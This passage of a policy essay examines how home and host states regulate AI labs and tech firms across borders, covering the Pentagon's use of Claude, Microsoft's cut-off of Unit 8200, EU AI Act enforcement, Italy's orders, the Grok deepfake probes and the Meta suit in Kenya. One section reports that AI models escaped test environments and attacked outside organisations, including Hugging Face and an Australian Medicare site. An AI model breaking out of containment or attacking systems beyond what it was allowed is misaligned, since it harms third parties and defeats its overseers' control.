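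The two sides also disagree about what happened afterwards. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, said on a podcast that Anthropic had asked Palantir about Claude's use in the raid (Fortune, 2026). Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* reports that a Palantir executive took an Anthropic official's remarks as disapproval. Anthropic told Axios that, beyond routine technical matters, it had not discussed any specific operation with its partners (*Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*, 2026).

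The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California appears to have examined the same episode, although its order does not name the operation. The court found no evidence of why an Anthropic executive had raised the subject, and Michael identified no attempt to stop the use. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic had no objection.

The United States attacked Iran the weekend after Trump's ban, and CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* cites sources who said the military was using Claude in the war. The News, relaying the Washington Post, reports that Claude was part of Maven, a Palantir system that helped identify and rank targets. The military struck about 1,000 of them in the first 24 hours.

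A host state that objects to how a home government uses a lab's models cannot expect help from that government, because it is the lab's customer. California's SB 53 makes an exception for lawful federal activity.

### How Microsoft cut off an Israeli unit

A home state could restrict a foreign military's access to its companies' models without limiting its own forces. In the best-documented case, however, only the company acted.

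On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, which intercepts communications for the Israeli military, was storing huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft had said in May that a review had found no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the August report, it hired an outside law firm to conduct another review.

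On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He cited Microsoft's standard terms, which prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft said it had not read the customer's files but had relied on its own business records, including data on how much storage the unit used in the Netherlands.

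Employees had protested for months against Microsoft's work with the Israeli military, and the company had fired several of them. They kept protesting, but Smith credited the Guardian's reporting, which drew on information that Microsoft could not get from its customer's files. No American agency is known to have ordered the cut-off.

The decision shows that a company can enforce a contract against a foreign army, even one allied with its home state, but that doing so may achieve little. Microsoft kept its other Israeli contracts, and the Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out within days of the story and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. A rule from the home state could have covered Amazon as well.

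### Do home states act only for themselves?

Most of the recent evidence suggests that a home state restrains its companies only when its own security or trade is at stake. Washington restricted chip sales to slow China's military, then approved some in return for a share of the revenue. It used export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 because it feared attacks on the United States. It cited American competitiveness to justify the FCPA pause. RUSI describes a government that controls its labs through economic pressure, with little mention of regulation.

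The history of the FCPA is the best evidence against that view. The United States bound its own companies for two decades before most of their competitors faced similar rules, and it kept the law when they complained. Its motives were mixed, but mixed motives were enough to produce a law that also protected foreigners. The conditions that helped it last were fairly specific:

- Public scandals had made inaction costly for politicians.
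- Nearly every country already banned the bribery of its own officials, so few governments could defend the practice openly.
- Company accounts gave prosecutors evidence at home.
- The convention eventually bound many of the main competitors.

AI meets some of these conditions. Labs that run their own models often have records at home, much as companies have accounts. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, which would bring it under the SEC's rules for listed companies. The FCPA already prohibits a lab from bribing a minister to win a contract, but it does not govern what the ministry does with the model. Governments broadly agree that fraud and hacking are wrong, so a home state could start with those.

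Home governments disagree about surveillance and autonomous weapons, and many of them buy these technologies. Another obstacle is that China is outside the OECD convention, so American labs can say that a strict rule would send their customers to Chinese competitors.

Future decisions could help to show whether home governments are motivated by more than self-interest. The clearest evidence that they are would be a US penalty against a lab for harm suffered only by foreigners, or a decision to block a profitable sale to a friendly government's police because of likely abuses. Human rights conditions in the AI exports programme would also be evidence if officials rejected packages that failed them. The self-interested view would gain support if the FTC left foreign users out of any case against the labs, or if Washington punished a company for refusing to serve an allied army. A single case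 would prove little either way, since security and human rights often favour the same decision. The most informative cases would be those in which the home state stands to lose money or an ally's goodwill by protecting foreigners.

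## Can the countries where the models are used regulate them instead?

A host state can protect its people without waiting for the home government, by making its own rules a condition of doing business in its market. A lab may then find it cheaper to follow those rules everywhere than to treat one country differently. This works best for countries with large, rich markets. Kenya, for example, has fewer paying customers for a lab to lose and fewer officials who can test a model.

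### When one market's rule changes a product everywhere

The law professor Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect", after the city where the EU has its main institutions. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020) she argues that EU rules can become global standards without any treaty, under five conditions:

- The market is too valuable for companies to leave.
- Its regulators have the expertise and legal powers to enforce the rules.
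- The rules are stricter than those elsewhere, so a product that meets them is legal almost everywhere.
- The rules apply to sales to local consumers, who cannot easily move, so a company cannot escape by moving its headquarters.
- Making a separate version for one market costs more than selling the strict version everywhere.

Apple's response to two EU laws shows how much the last condition matters. After the EU required phones to have USB-C charging ports, Apple put them in its new iPhones worldwide. But when another EU law made Apple allow rival app stores in 2024, it at first allowed them only in the EU, because a company can easily make its software work differently in different countries.

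An AI model has features of both kinds, because its training is the same everywhere but its filters can differ by country. A lab can also keep a product out of a market. In 2024 Meta released Llama 3.2 models that could interpret images, under a licence that excluded people and companies based in the EU.

Bradford also describes a second form of the effect, in which other governments copy the EU's laws. Brazil's data protection law, for example, closely resembles the EU's. A host state that copies a law gains its own legal powers, but it doesn't gain the EU's market or budget.

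### The EU's powers over foreign labs

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act against labs that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. It can demand documents, access models to test them and order labs to reduce risks, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). It can also fine a lab up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. At OpenAI's 2025 revenue, the maximum would be about $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of California's SB 53.

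The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies.

Two incidents from the summer are a harder test of regulation by the countries where models are used. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, the site for sharing models. Anthropic said Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three outside organisations. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post.

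Both labs gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission was asking how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the labs had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open as early as December, but that the Commission said it was still assessing the labs' replies.

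The labs have a serious legal defence, because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 gives that argument some support, since it requires developers of the most powerful models to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. If the exemption applies, the EU's most powerful AI regulator would have little authority over internal agents like the one that broke into the Australian Medicare website.

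The AI Office also has few staff for this work. Its model evaluation unit had 36 people when the new powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). RUSI finds that labs are reluctant to give the office access to their models because it is a regulator. In an open letter to EU leaders, researchers and campaign groups said that the strictest duties still depend on what labs report about themselves, and asked for the means to check those claims.

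Regulators who can't see inside a foreign lab can still hear from people who work there. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure tool through which people who work with AI providers can report violations. An engineer in San Francisco could use it to tell the Commission about a problem that European officials would otherwise miss.

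### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy acted against ChatGPT before the AI Act existed. At the end of March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, partly because the company had no clear legal basis for training on such data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after making several changes.

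Some of those changes applied only in Europe. OpenAI asked Italian users to confirm their age and gave people in Europe a form for objecting to the use of their data in training. That same week, it let users everywhere turn off their chat history, which also kept new conversations out of training. The worldwide change looks like a small Brussels effect, although OpenAI said it had been working on the feature for months.

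The Italian authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. Italy got the changes it wanted within a month by threatening OpenAI's access to the market, but three years later it had no money from the case.

DeepSeek was less cooperative. When the Italian authority asked in January 2025 what personal data its chatbot collected, the Chinese companies behind it replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority ordered them to stop processing Italians' data. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but people who had already installed it kept their copies, and anyone could download the model's open weights.

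Italy's competition authority had more success because it asked for less. In January 2026 it closed a separate case after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings that its answers could be wrong. A lab that denies having any obligations to a country may still agree to a minor change to keep its users there.

### The investigations into Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask the Grok chatbot to undress people in photographs. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated that figure from a sample.

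Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines temporarily blocked Grok in January, and restored access within weeks, after promises of stronger safeguards. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and the European Commission followed on 26 January. As pressure grew, X said that Grok would stop "undressing" real people in places where this is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). This part of X's response was the opposite of a Brussels effect, because the company set different limits in different countries and left people elsewhere with less protection.

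Ofcom (2026) said in February that the Online Safety Act applies to images that users share with each other on X, but that Ofcom could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok app. Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block a site, but the legal requirements are strict and it does not expect to use this power routinely.

Grok kept producing such images. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that sexual deepfakes were still on the service. In October, Ofcom began deciding whether X had broken the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). By then, X had changed its age checks to block pornography for children and unverified users.

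The EU has also changed its AI Act, which since 2 December has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more rules or should enforce the ones it has. The ban fills a gap, since it covers the tool itself as well as the platform where people share the images, but it will achieve little if investigations keep taking a year.

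| Host-state action | Result | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy against ChatGPT (2023) | Four-week suspension, then changes | €15 million, annulled by a court |
| Italian data protection order against DeepSeek (2025) | App left Italian stores | None |
| Britain against X over Grok (2026) | Decision pending in October | None by October |
| EU against X over Grok (2026) | Investigation open in early December | None by early December |
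| EU against OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) | Information requests | None by early December |

The EU fined X €120 million in December 2025 in a case that did not involve Grok. Regulators objected partly to the blue check marks on X accounts, which they considered deceptive. X challenged the fine in court but also proposed changes, which the EU accepted in July 2026, according to Lecourrier.vn's *L’UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l’amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026).

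### Suing Meta in Kenya over violence in Ethiopia

Courts in the countries where the models are used can act too. In November 2021, gunmen in Ethiopia killed Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor, after Facebook posts attacked him and revealed where he could be found. The following year, his son Abrham sued Meta in Kenya, together with a human rights researcher and a Kenyan legal group. They say Facebook's algorithm spread hatred during Ethiopia's civil war, and they want Meta to change the algorithm and pay into a large fund for victims.

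The case was linked to Kenya because moderators in Nairobi reviewed posts from Ethiopia. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over a company not registered in the country. On 3 April 2025 the High Court in Nairobi ruled that it could hear the case, but it did not decide whether Meta was liable.

The Rohingya refugees had taken a similar complaint to Meta's home courts in California and lost because they filed too late. Suing in Africa avoids American deadlines, Section 230 and forum non conveniens, but makes it harder to get Meta's internal documents and to collect any award. California's law on foreign judgments could help plaintiffs collect if the state's courts accepted that the Kenyan court had jurisdiction over Meta, but it does not cover an order to change an algorithm. A similar case against an AI lab would depend on finding a local link, such as workers in Nairobi who label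 its data.

### Fines that nobody can collect

California's law on foreign judgments also excludes fines and other penalties. A Kenyan patient might use it to collect damages from a lab, but Kenya's data protection regulator could not use it to collect a fine for the same mistake.

A country can fine a foreign company but may struggle to collect the money. Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sells a face-search service to police forces. Data protection authorities in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have fined it about €95 million in total, including €5.2 million that France added because Clearview had ignored an earlier order. There is no public record that it has paid. The company has no office in the EU for officials to search, and it isn't known to have a bank account there that they could reach.

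Countries can enforce their rules more easily against the major labs. OpenAI has offices in several European cities and earns money from European customers, so it would lose far more than Clearview by ignoring a fine. But a lab with no local staff or revenue could ignore a small country's fine. Its engineers and records would also be abroad, so the regulator might struggle to prove a violation.

### How Washington pushes back

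The US government has threatened countries that regulate or tax its technology companies. In February 2025 President Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and regulations that he saw as unfair. That June he broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax within days. In December the US trade representative threatened to restrict European companies, naming the French lab Mistral among others, if the EU kept enforcing its digital rules against American companies.

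Washington has also targeted individuals. In December 2025 the State Department imposed visa bans on Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the bloc's digital rules, and four campaigners against online abuse and disinformation. One was Imran Ahmed, head of the group that later counted Grok's images. An official in a small country who hopes to study, work or visit family in the United States may hesitate to sign an order against an American lab.

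The US can also use ordinary legal methods. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support X's court challenge to the €120 million fine. The Commission replied that the EU has a "sovereign right" to pass laws that protect its citizens.

These threats have not stopped the EU from fining X or questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, but they worked on Canada, which sends most of its exports to the United States. A host state therefore needs a large market both to influence the lab and to withstand pressure from the lab's government.

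### What allies did after losing access

The June order against Anthropic showed allies that a foreign government can also take a model away. On 16 June the New York Post reported that the Trump administration would not exempt other members of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026), which relays the Post's story, says that the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, had sought an exemption for British citizens and companies. An unnamed official called the idea "completely illogical", because the order was meant to keep the technology American.

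It is unclear how hard the allies pressed. RUSI writes that leaders did not discuss the order when they met Trump and the heads of AI labs at the summit in France. The refusal also lasted only two weeks, because Washington lifted the controls at the end of June.

The episode strengthened the case for national models. According to RUSI, the European Commission had just announced a "technological sovereignty" package, with support for open-source AI and a proposed law to expand Europe's computing infrastructure. In Britain, a group of companies including the arms makers BAE Systems and Babcock announced plans for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Chile has launched Latam-GPT for Latin America, and there are regional models for Southeast Asia, India and the Arab world.

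Full independence will be much harder. UlizaLlama, an African model on RUSI's list, builds on Meta's Llama, and most countries still need American-designed chips to train a large model. But a modest local model can be enough for a hospital or tax office, and the US government can't switch it off. It also helps a government bargain for access to better models.

#### Blocking laws

Some governments forbid companies to obey another country's extraterritorial laws. The EU adopted such a blocking law in 1996 against American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. It bars European companies from complying with the listed US laws and lets them sue for losses those laws cause. Many companies left Iran anyway after the US restored sanctions in 2018, because they feared losing access to American banks more than a European penalty.

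China's commerce ministry issued its own rules in January 2021. If a foreign law improperly stops a Chinese person or company from doing normal business with a third country, that person or company must report it within 30 days. The government can then forbid compliance with that law. If a company complies anyway and harms a Chinese business, that business can sue it in a Chinese court.

These laws could put a data centre operator in a difficult position. Suppose a company operating in both China and Singapore stops renting chips to a Chinese customer because of the November 2026 US rule. If Beijing had issued an order against that rule, the customer could try to sue the company in China. But a blocking law would have done little about the June order, because a country can use such a law to punish a company that has property there, but not to make a server in California respond to queries.

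### Is it wrong to govern foreigners' use from the home state?

Anger at the June order was partly about losing a useful product, but there is also an objection of principle. Criddle thinks that laws imposed from abroad can violate a people's right to self-determination. His examples include the EU's rules on AI, so the objection is not only to American power.

Defenders of extraterritorial law reply that it can protect everyone when governments fail to agree, and may even push them towards an agreement. Criddle doubts this because, he says, states usually extend their laws abroad only once it is clear that other countries do not support the policy, and doing so often harms those countries.

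Rules on a company's own conduct at home are easier to defend. If the United States requires a lab in San Francisco to test its models and secure its servers, it is governing Americans who can vote and work in America. Kenyans get a safer product without being told how to behave. Criddle himself accepts that a state may apply its laws to its own citizens abroad if they keep their political rights.

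That reply is less convincing when the rule determines what foreigners can do with the model. A requirement to refuse help with nerve gas is easy to defend, because almost every country has joined the treaty that bans chemical weapons. But a requirement to describe Taiwan or abortion in a particular way regulates public debate in Kenya, even though it formally applies only to the lab. The home state could leave such questions to each host state's law, but it should make an exception for host government requests that violate widely accepted human rights, or it would be helping governments censor their critics.

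### What governments can do together

Cooperation would avoid some of these conflicts. The United States, Britain, the EU, Kenya and six others founded a network of government AI safety institutes in 2024. China is not a member. In 2025 several institutes jointly tested how well AI agents resisted fraud and protected sensitive information, in languages that included Swahili. Joint testing gives Kenya expertise it could not easily afford alone, and may reveal failures that tests in English miss.

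The network cannot make a lab hand over a model, delay a release or fix a fault. Some members, above all the EU, have such powers under their own laws, but joining the network does not give them any. According to Uuk, the EU is seeking a wider pact through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Canada has proposed an international "Technology Stability Board" for AI. Neither proposal yet gives anyone new powers.

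Under mutual legal assistance treaties, police or prosecutors in one country can ask another to collect evidence for a criminal case. If the US accepts an Australian request, an American court can order an AI lab to produce its records. The process often takes months, and regulators investigating unsafe design or patients seeking damages generally can't use it.

Britain and Australia also have agreements with the United States that let their authorities send orders for electronic data directly to American companies in serious criminal cases. This is faster, but the agreements don't cover changes to a model.

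The home state can also refuse to help foreign investigators. French prosecutors are investigating X over Grok's sexual deepfakes, among other matters. In April 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the US Justice Department had declined to help them because it considered the case an attempt to regulate speech.
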